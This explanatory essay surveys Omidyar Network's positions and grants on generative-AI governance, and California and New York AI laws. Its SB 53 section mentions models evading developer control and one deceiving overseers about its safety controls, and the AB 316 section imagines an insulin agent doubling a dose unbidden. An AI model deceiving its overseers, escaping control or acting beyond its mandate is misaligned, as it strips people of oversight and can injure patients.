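# Omidyar Network's positions on generative AI governance since 2023

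## Omidyar Network and what it has published on generative AI

Omidyar Network is an American philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004. Since September 2023 it has taken public positions on generative AI, meaning systems, such as chatbots built on large language models, that produce text, images, code or other content. Its core view, which has changed little, is that many people and firms should shape the technology, that public rules should bind the companies building it, and that employers should use it to support workers instead of replacing them.

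*Who We Are* describes Omidyar Network's two legal arms, a charitable foundation that makes grants to nonprofits and a limited liability company that invests in for-profit startups. The company can also fund nonprofits that are not public charities, such as "social welfare organizations", which US law gives more freedom to lobby. The Omidyars finance both arms. Together they have committed more than $1.94 billion over two decades, including for work with little connection to generative AI, such as digital identity systems. The average award in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000. Staff choose whom to fund and do not accept unsolicited proposals.

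Grantees control their own priorities and public statements, so a grantee's demand for a new AI law does not by itself represent Omidyar Network's position.

### The position paper of September 2023

*Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* is the fullest statement of Omidyar Network's thinking. It is five pages long, including the cover, and much of it is an appeal to other foundations to join in. Staff spoke to hundreds of people before writing it, including AI executives, venture capitalists, lawmakers, activists and artists. It starts from the premise that generative AI should benefit society and that people and communities should not have to adapt to it, and then sets out three principles.

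Under "inclusive participation and connection", Omidyar Network asks who makes the technology and for whom. It wants people of varied backgrounds to help design, deploy and monitor AI systems, and it opposes leaving decisions to a few, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy". Omidyar Network, which is funded by one family's fortune, could have said more about the wealthy. The "connection" part of the principle reflects its fear that generative AI could deepen isolation. It expects communities of colour, emerging economies and young people to be harmed most by the technology.

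The principle about work is "augmented human capability", which means that people do more, and do it better, with AI's help. Omidyar Network contrasts this with the "wholesale replacement of jobs, industries, or human judgment". Someone can object to wholesale replacement and still accept a good deal of ordinary automation, and the organisation did not say where it would draw the line. It promised to work for a wide sharing of productivity gains, so that workers, consumers and communities profit along with shareholders.

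Under the heading "regulation and innovation", Omidyar Network responds to the common complaint that rules slow technology down. It argues that good governance can encourage advances, and cites nuclear technology and biomedicine as complex fields that policymakers and business leaders have dealt with before. It asks government and industry to build accountability systems that prevent severe harms, establish liability, create public alternatives to commercial products and give injured people a remedy. It usually calls such laws, standards and oversight "guardrails". The two precedents support the claim that societies can regulate a dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence that regulation helps innovation, and the organisation gave no worked example of it doing so.

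Omidyar Network wants to prevent bias and discrimination in automated decisions, sophisticated misinformation and disinformation, the elimination of occupations and industries, and bioweapons. It groups these as "current and extreme harms" and does not rank them. Bias, job loss and disinformation come up again under the three principles. Bioweapons are not mentioned again, unless the later phrase "severe harms" covers them.

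The paper provides little evidence. The only outside authority it cites is the US Surgeon General, on loneliness, and every link leads to one of Omidyar Network's own earlier publications. It is better read as a declaration of intent, and a fairly full one. The organisation pledges to support legislation, standards and international agreements, to build civil society's skill in impact assessment and technical audits, to back public and open-source alternatives, and to invest for profit where that serves the public interest. None of these pledges came with a sum or a date. The web version, *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future*, is labelled "Point of View" and was still online with the same wording in August 2026, including a forecast that society had two to three years to act.

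### Money, strategy and leadership since then

A sum followed within three months. On 5 December 2023 Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI, divided among three areas:

- **Inclusion.** Partners would bring a wider range of people into AI development and debate, through outside testing of AI systems, more representative data and public assemblies on AI governance.
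- **Competition and alternatives.** Partners would develop third-party audits, explore open-source and publicly owned models, and study the concentration of power in the industry. The organisation also planned to put money into venture capital funds whose companies use generative AI in fields such as medical diagnosis, chip design and car batteries.
- **Workers.** Labour groups and their allies would build coalitions to influence how employers introduce AI and who gains from it.

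The areas closely match the three principles, but Omidyar Network did not announce work in any of them on bioweapons, the most extreme harm on its own list. The announcement came after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November and reinstated him within days. Omidyar Network read the episode as a sign of growing rifts over who should govern AI. The $30 million was one contribution to a joint effort by ten philanthropies. The MacArthur Foundation lists the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Open Society Foundations among the members.

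In July 2024 Omidyar Network announced that the whole organisation would concentrate on technology's role in society, working through policy, markets, culture and technology itself (Omidyar Network, 2024). Until then it had worked on technology, the economy and what it calls belonging, which covers inclusion and social connection. It set aside a quarter of its 2025 programme budget for final grants to groups that no longer fitted its focus, and it ruled out several related fields, including robotics and gene editing. It also kept its focus on the United States, although a year earlier it had named emerging economies among the places that generative AI would hurt most. It resumed investing in technology companies, as it had done before 2018, and in 2024 it led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers.

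Generative AI was a main reason for the change, but the new strategy is broader. Omidyar Network's page on technology governance lists online safety, competition, public digital infrastructure and workers' rights as its lines of work. Much of this work concerns social media and the large platforms as much as AI models.

The strategy came with a new mission, to bend the digital revolution "toward shared power, prosperity, and possibility". *Unpacking our new mission* (2024), published three months later, explains the three nouns. On shared *power*, Omidyar Network observes that corporations and their investors hold most of the power over technology. It wants government, as the people's representative, to have more control over where technology goes, and individuals and communities to have more voice and choice in how it affects them. Its account of shared *prosperity* draws on the economists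 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue in their book *Power and Progress* that automation spreads its gains less widely when it does not also create enough new tasks for people. Shared *possibility* means optimism about what technology can do, together with the public goods and responsible companies that would justify it.

After 2023, Omidyar Network's emphasis shifted from dispersing control to transferring some of it from companies to the state. The 2023 position paper included governments among those who should not hold concentrated control, but a year later Omidyar Network wanted government to have "greater control over the direction tech takes". The two positions are compatible if new public powers come with limits, and the July strategy does ask for "clear checks on power".

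Omidyar Network will consider its mission accomplished when everyone in society has the power to shape the digital future, shares in its benefits and feels optimistic about the result. None of these three goals has a measure. Meanwhile, the organisation tracks its own contribution by looking for early signs of change. Funders who work on large social systems, where no single grant decides the outcome, often take this approach, but it is hard to see what would count as failure.

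The largest funding commitment Omidyar Network has joined is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that it co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation. In October 2025, the coalition promised $500 million over five years for work on labour and the economy, the humanities (chiefly the protection of artists' and creators' work), security, democracy and education, as Omidyar Network announced in *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Six of the ten foundations had also taken part in the joint effort of 2023.

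Under the launch announcement, each member makes its own grants in line with the shared priorities, and there is also a separate pooled fund. Show notes for TechStuff's *You Didn't Get a Vote on AI's Future* (2026), a podcast interview with the heads of the two co-chairing foundations, do not make this distinction and describe the members as "pooling $500 million". The pooled fund has started small, awarding $8 million to its first 12 organisations and reserving another $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The launch announcement does not give Omidyar Network's own share, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the members' separate grantmaking would have happened anyway.

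Michele Jawando, the organisation's president at the time of the launch, became chief executive in April 2026. She succeeded Mike Kubzansky, who had held the post since 2018 and left to build a new entity for AI investment in the public interest. Jawando is a civil rights lawyer who worked for members of Congress, the think tank Center for American Progress and Google, where she was a senior executive, before joining Omidyar Network in 2021. Omidyar Network (2026) described the handover as a planned succession and credited her with a central part in designing the current strategy, which suggests continuity.

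The Associated Press reported the succession in a story that Action News Jax ran as *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026). Jawando told the agency that the trouble was that "we don't have a public governance framework", not that some companies were too responsible and others were not. The agency calls Omidyar Network "left-leaning" and discloses that the organisation funds its AI coverage, but says it alone is responsible for the content. The only outside source in the story, the head of an accelerator for technology nonprofits, welcomes the appointment. Omidyar Network also pays freelance journalists through a residency programme and leaves them full editorial control. In November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026), relayed a ZeroHedge report that The New York Times had run an article about Anthropic's staff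 without disclosing its author's earlier $50,000 residency. 凤凰网 noted no direct evidence of interference.

### What kinds of text these are

Most of Omidyar Network's publications on AI are short position statements that contain little data, describe no methods and cite few sources. The longer texts date from 2023 and 2024, and the organisation appears to have issued no new position paper or strategy statement since Jawando's appointment. Its output in the summer of 2026 was statements, letters and interviews.

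These texts commit the organisation to different degrees. The position paper represents the whole organisation, but in general terms. The 2024 strategy statement went further in practice because it moved money and ended some grants, although Omidyar Network called its examples of future work "illustrative rather than definitive". A signed essay in an outside journal commits its writer more than the writer's employer. One such essay, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, makes Omidyar Network's case for society steering technology and bases part of its argument on the warning about human extinction that more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers signed in May 2023. The position paper contains nothing comparable on extinction, which is a reason not to treat the essay's wording as the organisation's formal position.

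The chief executive issues policy statements in response to events, usually within a day. In December 2025, Omidyar Network (2025) condemned President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In August 2026, after Meta settled a case with 51 attorneys general over social media's harms to children, Jawando called for nationwide design standards that would also cover AI chatbots (Omidyar Network, 2026). Omidyar Network takes a side in such statements but seldom endorses a detailed remedy.

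Omidyar Network's letters on bills are more exact, because each endorses a numbered bill and so lets a reader compare the organisation's general principles with legal text it was willing to support. Its page *Policy Positions & Endorsements* says that it endorses state and federal legislation, and between June and August 2026 it wrote to California legislators in support of at least five bills. Deb (2026), a letter from Anamitra Deb, the senior vice president for programs and policy, backs a voluntary scheme for checking AI systems against safety standards, and Omidyar Network (2026) supports the companion bill on AI auditors. The other letters concern companion chatbots and children (Deb, 2026), workplace surveillance (Omidyar Network, 2026) and the use of AI in open government (Omidyar Network, 2026). The reasoning in the letters is brief, and they share a stock paragraph about the founder's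 work at PayPal and eBay. The letter on safety standards cites no studies, while the chatbot letter cites two surveys of young people's chatbot use, one by Common Sense Media, which Jawando has described as a partner.

Interviews commit the organisation least, because speakers answer questions on the spot, but they can contain detail that the formal texts lack. Speaking to PBS News Hour for *The debate over how to protect children as AI use grows* (2026), Jawando criticised a children's safety bill that the House of Representatives had passed. She said it put too much of the burden on parents and lacked a duty of care, which she described as an obligation on companies to design products to be as safe as possible. She also said the same design standards should protect adults, including older people.

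## Who should hold power over AI: competition, public alternatives, and worker and public voice

Omidyar Network uses "shared power" to mean at least three things. It wants more firms to compete in AI. It wants public AI, meaning computing power, data or models that government owns or funds and opens to researchers, small firms and communities. And it wants people affected by AI, including workers, to have a say in how companies build it and how employers introduce it. When Omidyar Network explained its mission in 2024, it listed workers' voices, checks on concentrated markets and open-source systems together.

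Competition, public alternatives, and worker and public voice can each exist without the others. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which gave OpenAI a new competitor but gave workers and citizens no more say over AI. In the Hollywood actors' strike of 2023, the union won contract terms on consent and pay for digital copies of performers, but the number of studios and AI companies stayed the same. A state could also build a public computing centre without consulting anyone about its use.

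### The competition argument

Anamitra Deb made the case for competition most directly in November 2023, while Sam Altman's future at OpenAI was still undecided. In *Open AI saga raises important questions about the future of generative AI*, Deb wrote that AI start-ups depend completely on a few Big Tech companies for "cash, cloud, compute, and market distribution", which gives a handful of people in Silicon Valley far too much influence over where AI goes. Deb argued that society would do better if decisions, profits and markets were less concentrated.

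The claim about dependence is the best supported. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary that argues for regulation. It adds that software developers who build on a closed model find it costly to switch. When OpenAI changed the access points for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations.

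It is less certain whether dependence amounts to control. The OpenAI crisis suggests that it sometimes does. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud supplier, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and the board gave way within days even though it had full legal authority. But Microsoft did not own OpenAI outright, and the two companies have often been in conflict since.

Omidyar Network made similar arguments before generative AI became a public issue. Its 2020 paper *Unchecked Power* attributes the dominance of platforms such as Google and Facebook to consumer data and to network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. The paper proposes remedies including antitrust action, reversing past mergers, and rules requiring platforms to work with rival services. It also warns that competition is not enough, because breaking up Facebook without a strong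 federal privacy law might start a "race to the bottom" in which more companies compete to harvest people's data. The same warning applies to AI, where a market with ten companies competing for teenagers' attention with companion chatbots would be more competitive than a market with two, but possibly worse.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, deny that the market for AI models tends towards monopoly. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could. Railways are a standard example, because laying track is expensive and carrying one more passenger costs almost nothing. AI looks similar, since training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap.

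Goldstein and Salib think the resemblance is misleading, partly because training costs are small compared with the market they open up. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. They also point out that followers catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and by late 2024 DeepSeek had trained a better one for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's research costs, but later imitators need not repeat the research. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which would bring the cost of a $100 million model down to about $12.5 million in two years.

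Goldstein and Salib also weaken the argument about user data that Omidyar Network relied on in 2020. They argue that since late 2024 developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, so a large store of user data matters less. This doesn't affect Deb's argument, which never depended on data. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, while Deb is concerned with where a start-up gets its computing power and how it reaches customers. A rival may be able to train a good model cheaply and still depend on Big Tech for both.

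Cheap followers have not yet taken much of the market, either. Brookings cites research finding that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. The revenue figure overstates the gap because many open models are free, but the usage figure is harder to dismiss.

The two sides also measure different things. Goldstein and Salib judge the market by price, quality and innovation, and it looks healthy on those measures. For example, OpenAI's price for its best public model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens during 2025. They advise governments to do nothing about market power for now, because some of it may help fund innovation. Omidyar Network is asking who decides, which is a separate question from whether prices are low. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies have no monopoly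 power and thin profit margins "and nonetheless are immensely powerful". If that is right, Omidyar Network's complaint could hold even in a competitive market, but antitrust law would then do little to remedy it. AI-safety advocates also object that more rivals might mean a faster and more dangerous race.

### Antitrust, open source and CalCompute

Omidyar Network says on its technology governance page that it funds groups seeking stronger competition laws in Washington, the states and Europe, and helps smaller technology companies explain to policymakers how larger rivals' conduct hurts them. It supports antitrust enforcement when monopolies obstruct rivals, infringe on consumer choice and safety, "and cease to innovate". If all three conditions must hold, that support would not apply to action against the leading AI companies, since they are plainly still innovating.

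Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, reduce dependence on the companies that make them. Users still need computing power, which public AI could provide. Omidyar Network argues that publicly owned infrastructure can serve social goals instead of profit and bring start-ups, researchers and communities into AI development.

California's CalCompute is the main test of the idea so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law that Omidyar Network endorsed, in September 2025. The law provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027. The law does not pay for any computers, and it made the scheme conditional on the legislature funding it.

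Even a well-funded CalCompute would be small compared with private data centres. Brookings cites a McKinsey estimate that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on them worldwide by 2030, far beyond any state's means. A public cluster could help a university test commercial models or a small firm train a specialised one, but it would not give California much influence over what the frontier labs build. It would also need chips from the same few suppliers the labs use. Public ownership would not by itself give the public a say, because somebody would still have to decide who gets time on the machines.

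### Augmentation, replacement and worker voice

On its business and investment page, Omidyar Network repeats its 2023 preference for augmentation, in which a tool extends what a worker can do, over wholesale replacement of workers.

In practice the two overlap. Suppose a tool lets each customer-service agent handle twice as many calls. It augments every agent who keeps a job, but if the number of calls stays the same, the employer needs only half as many agents. Whether the others lose their jobs depends on demand and on how the employer uses the time saved, neither of which the tool's design determines.

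A better test, from Acemoglu and Johnson, is whether the economy as a whole gains enough new tasks for people. In a passage that Omidyar Network quotes, they name four forces that used to spread prosperity and have weakened in the digital age: new tasks for less-educated workers, countervailing powers, political representation and government's ability to regulate. Three of the four are about power, which helps explain why Omidyar Network treats worker voice as a means to shared prosperity as well as a right. The argument depends on employers being able to choose between kinds of technology. If automating a job becomes much cheaper than redesigning it, a union may delay automation or win compensation for workers without preventing the job from being automated.

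Deb has also argued that workers should have a say in decisions whatever AI's effect on jobs turns out to be. In *Shaping an Inclusive AI Future*, a talk to a design conference, Deb (2025) said that nobody knows whether AI will replace all workers or make them all more productive, and that the answer probably lies in between. He said it may take five or ten years to find out, and that leaving workers out of decisions in the meantime leads to "adverse outcomes every single time". He gave no evidence for so strong a claim, but the underlying point is sound, because workers whom AI is about to replace need bargaining power at least as much as workers whom it will help.

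Following this reasoning, Omidyar Network funds unions, think tanks and coalitions, partly to strengthen organised workers' capacity to bargain over new technology. One grant went to the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the technology arm of the largest American union federation. But only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union, so bargaining leaves most workers out. Omidyar Network therefore also backs groups that want laws on workplace surveillance and on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and rate work.

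### New York's law on fashion models

Deb's favourite example of worker voice comes from the Model Alliance, a group of fashion models and an Omidyar Network partner. He says that through New York's Fashion Workers Act, models won a say over AI-generated images of their bodies, the copyright and other intellectual property rights needed to license those images, and a share of the proceeds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024.

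The act gives models less than that. It covers digital replicas, which are computer-generated likenesses that substantially replicate or replace a model's appearance or performance, and it exempts routine retouching. An agency must have the model's written consent to a replica, stating its scope, purpose, duration and rate of pay. The consent must be separate from the representation contract, so an agency cannot hide it among the terms a model signs to get work. Each model can therefore refuse a replica, and has the information needed to negotiate a price. This is a real gain for models, who mostly work as independent contractors and cannot easily form a union.

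The act protects models against unauthorised copying, but it does not give them copyright, which is a matter of federal law. It also doesn't set a minimum fee or guarantee a share of profits, so a newcomer with little leverage may accept a poor offer. A brand can still generate a wholly artificial model who resembles nobody in particular. There is then no one to ask for consent, and models lose the work along with the photographer, stylist and make-up artist.

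### Collective Constitutional AI

In its $30 million programme of 2023, Omidyar Network promised to support public assemblies on AI governance. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, ran an experiment in training an AI model on principles written by the public. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that its own staff had compiled. During training, a grader model picks which of two answers fits a principle better, and the system becomes more likely to give answers of that kind.

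For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the survey company did not track. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in pilot runs had been confused. On Polis, an online deliberation platform, participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that this kind of training could not meet.

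The software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A statement's "group-aware consensus" (GAC) score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B that did. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agreed, the statement scored 0.38, far below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Since neither share can exceed 1, every statement that passed had the support of at least 72% of each group.

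*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, because the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. A different problem was that the method dropped statements for lack of agreement, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore recorded what most people already agreed on and omitted the conflicts that most need a democratic decision. When its principles clashed, the researchers left the trade-off to the model.

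About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions:

- **Ability.** The public model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the model with Anthropic's constitution.
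- **Bias.** The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with an especially large drop for disability.
- **Human ratings.** Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and only a borderline one in harmlessness.
- **Political opinions.** The public model's answers to opinion polls were less like Americans' own, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think it declined to give opinions more often.

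The experiment shows that a company can use public input without making a model less capable. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, says the team might not have managed the training without close help from the method's original developers. A public body trying the same thing would need a company's cooperation.

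CIP hoped that AI developers would build such processes into their main models. Anthropic did so once, in a small way, when it added a principle on disability rights from the 2023 experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. Two Anthropic employees were the lead authors, and several Claude models contributed (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, credits feedback from outside experts, and Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. The announcement does not mention the 2023 experiment, though some of the public's preferences may survive in the text.

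Anthropic still asks the public for its views. In late 2025 it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, about fifty times as many people as it consulted in 2023, but this time it asked about their hopes and fears instead of having them draft rules. Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more formal role for the public, a council of randomly selected citizens to consider AI constitutions. The council's influence would depend on whether companies had to act on its conclusions.

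Even a constitution written by the public would not cover some important decisions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts Anthropic's dispute with the US government over autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, in which the limits on military use came from a contract. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's constitution does not govern military deployments.

### Omidyar Network's own power

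Omidyar Network's critics can turn its argument about concentrated power against it. In Pluribus News' 2025 article *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry policy coalition Chamber of Progress, said the strategy was to create and fund many nonprofits that form "kind of an echo chamber", although the money comes from one source. Deb acknowledged the billionaire backing but called Omidyar Network's spending "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with what the industry can spend.

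Deb is probably right about the amounts. Omidyar Network had put a little over $10 million into California groups and companies in about 18 months, while its opponents include companies worth trillions of dollars. But Kovacevich was questioning how many independent voices there are, and comparing budgets does not answer that. Recipients included California Common Cause, Common Sense Media, TechEquity and Tech Oversight California, all active in state policymaking. A legislator who hears from four groups may not realise that they share a funder. However, Common Cause dates from 1970 and Common Sense Media from 2003, so Omidyar Network did not create them to repeat its views. Grantees told Pluribus News that Omidyar Network trusts them to lead, though they have a reason to speak well of a funder.

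Alongside this spending, Omidyar Network endorsed 17 AI-related bills in California in 2025, though it later withdrew one endorsement. Newsom signed nine of them, which Deb called "a very immediate metric of success". Omidyar Network also has a financial interest in Anthropic, one of the companies whose power it wants to limit. It and two other foundations bought nearly 50,000 Anthropic shares in 2024, but the holding is too small to give it any control over the company.

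In its 2023 position paper, Omidyar Network named the wealthy among those who should not hold concentrated power over technology. That standard applies to its own influence too. The industry outspends it, but this is only a partial defence, because the people affected by AI do not choose Omidyar Network's grants or the bills it endorses. The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which it supports with other philanthropies, comes closer to meeting the standard. Young people advise the fund, which awarded $2.4 million to 18 organisations in 2025.

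## Accountability: laws, liability and the role of the states

Omidyar Network uses "accountability" to mean that companies should answer to someone other than themselves for what their AI does. Before any harm occurs, a company should be required to test its systems, write a safety plan and disclose what it finds. After a harm, injured people or public prosecutors should be able to take the company to court. Outsiders should also be able to check the company's claims, with help from independent auditors and employees who can report dangers without losing their jobs.

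Omidyar Network called for much of this in general terms in its 2023 position paper. In May 2025 Mike Kubzansky, then chief executive, gave a more practical list of policies that states were considering and that he said Congress should learn from. The list included third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and "adverse-event reporting", a term from medicine for reporting harm that a treatment may have caused (Omidyar Network, 2025).

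These measures depend on one another. A published safety plan achieves little if nobody can check that the company follows it, and a right to sue is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the system failed.

### From principles to bills

Omidyar Network endorsed 17 California bills in 2025, and Newsom signed nine of them. Pluribus News reported that the organisation had withdrawn one endorsement but did not name the bill or give the reason.

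On 15 October Omidyar Network (2025) listed the nine bills and called them all "AI-related", which is a loose use of the term. SB 53 and AB 316 deal directly with AI, as does AB 853, which requires platforms to label AI-generated content. AB 325 applies antitrust law to price-fixing by algorithm. The other five cover data brokers, browser privacy settings, social media warning labels, antitrust penalties and quantum computing. They fit Omidyar Network's wider technology agenda better than they fit a programme on generative AI.

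In the same announcement, Anamitra Deb called the new laws a platform to build on and named protecting workers from automated decision systems as one of the goals. By Omidyar Network's own descriptions, none of the nine laws provides that protection. CalMatters' *Omidyar Network* records the organisation's support for SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of such systems to discipline and dismiss people, but Newsom vetoed the bill that month. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. McNerney's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026) describes it as preventing AI from firing or disciplining workers on its own.

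### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

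Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gives the example of a model that gives deceptive information about how well its safety controls are working. The developer must disclose the deception if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

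Each company still writes its own safety plan, and no official has to approve it. The law creates no new liability for harm, as Wiener's release acknowledges, and it does not require an audit. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

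Omidyar Network emphasised other parts of SB 53. On 12 September, Omidyar Network (2025) praised the bill's mix of public computing, whistleblower protection and transparency. When Newsom signed it, Omidyar Network (2025) said it would "reassure investors" and "accelerate responsible innovation". The October list included only two parts of the law, CalCompute and whistleblower protections for AI workers, and left out the safety plans and incident reports that make up most of it. CalCompute had no funding at the time, and the new whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on critical safety risks.

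Omidyar Network (2025) endorsed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 October, when the bill was stricter than California's SB 53. That version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

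| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as endorsed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

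When it endorsed the bill, Omidyar Network praised the safety plans, the disclosure of dangerous behaviour or theft, and enforcement by the attorney general. The law New York enacted kept all three but was weaker than the bill, because it dropped the ban on release. Omidyar Network's endorsement had not mentioned the ban, which was the bill's most demanding provision.

Kubzansky compared the RAISE Act to seat belts and drug trials, but the rules for both are stricter than the act. Regulators require a particular device in every car, and a drug company has to prove to a public agency that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Even the original RAISE Act let the developer judge whether its own model was too dangerous to release.

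### Suing over an injury: AB 316

When someone sues over harm caused by an AI, AB 316 forbids anyone who developed, modified or used the AI to argue in their defence that it acted on its own. For example, a clinic might use an AI agent to adjust diabetic patients' insulin, and the agent might double a dose without anyone telling it to. If the patient collapsed and sued, neither the clinic nor the company that built the agent could defend itself by arguing that no human chose the dose.

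In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient must still show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury and the resulting losses. A wrong dose does not by itself prove carelessness, so the patient would need evidence that, for instance, the clinic let the agent change prescriptions without a nurse's review, or that the developer never tested the agent on patients with kidney disease. AB 316 expressly preserves the defendants' ability to argue that the illness caused the collapse, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that someone else was at fault.

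The patient could also claim that the agent was a defective product, which does not require proof of carelessness. But courts have not settled when software counts as a product. For either claim, the defendants hold the best evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. The patient's lawyers would have to obtain it through the court and pay experts to interpret it.

AB 316 removes one defence and leaves the rest of liability law unchanged. Omidyar Network's one-line description of it is accurate, but the law falls well short of the "liability framework" the organisation wanted from the federal government that year.

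### Voluntary audits: SB 813 and AB 1405

In June 2026 Omidyar Network returned to independent verification, which had been dropped from SB 53. Deb (2026) wrote to McNerney in support of SB 813, describing it as a "two-tiered, voluntary framework" for evaluating AI systems. The state would set target outcomes for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and accredited independent experts would verify whether a system achieved them. In the version before the Assembly committee in July, a seven-member commission would write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it.

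The design is attractive because experts can revise a standard faster than legislators can amend a statute. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or, in practice, binding. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that requirements could differ from state to state, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar but distinct schemes.

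Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but by then legislators had removed the commission and both tiers. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so auditors will decide much of what they check. Working groups will help identify standards, but the agency does not have to set outcomes for AI systems, although doing so was central to the scheme Deb had described.

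Companies do not have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Financial auditing works in much the same way, and its familiar weakness is that auditors want to keep their clients. The law offers developers one modest incentive to commission an audit. If the maker of the insulin agent had commissioned one under the scheme, it could show the audit to the court, which would treat it as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

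The companion bill, AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates auditors more firmly. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws, and they may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. Legislators relaxed one safeguard while revising the bill, as the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could give a company a clean report and join its staff the following week.

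California has taken a useful first step, because companies cannot sensibly be required to hire auditors when hardly any qualified ones exist. Industry groups made this point against AB 1405, describing the field as "virtually non-existent". But the Illinois legislature went further in May 2026, when it passed a bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, that requires annual audits of large frontier developers. Omidyar Network's voluntary scheme was less demanding than what these two companies were willing to accept.

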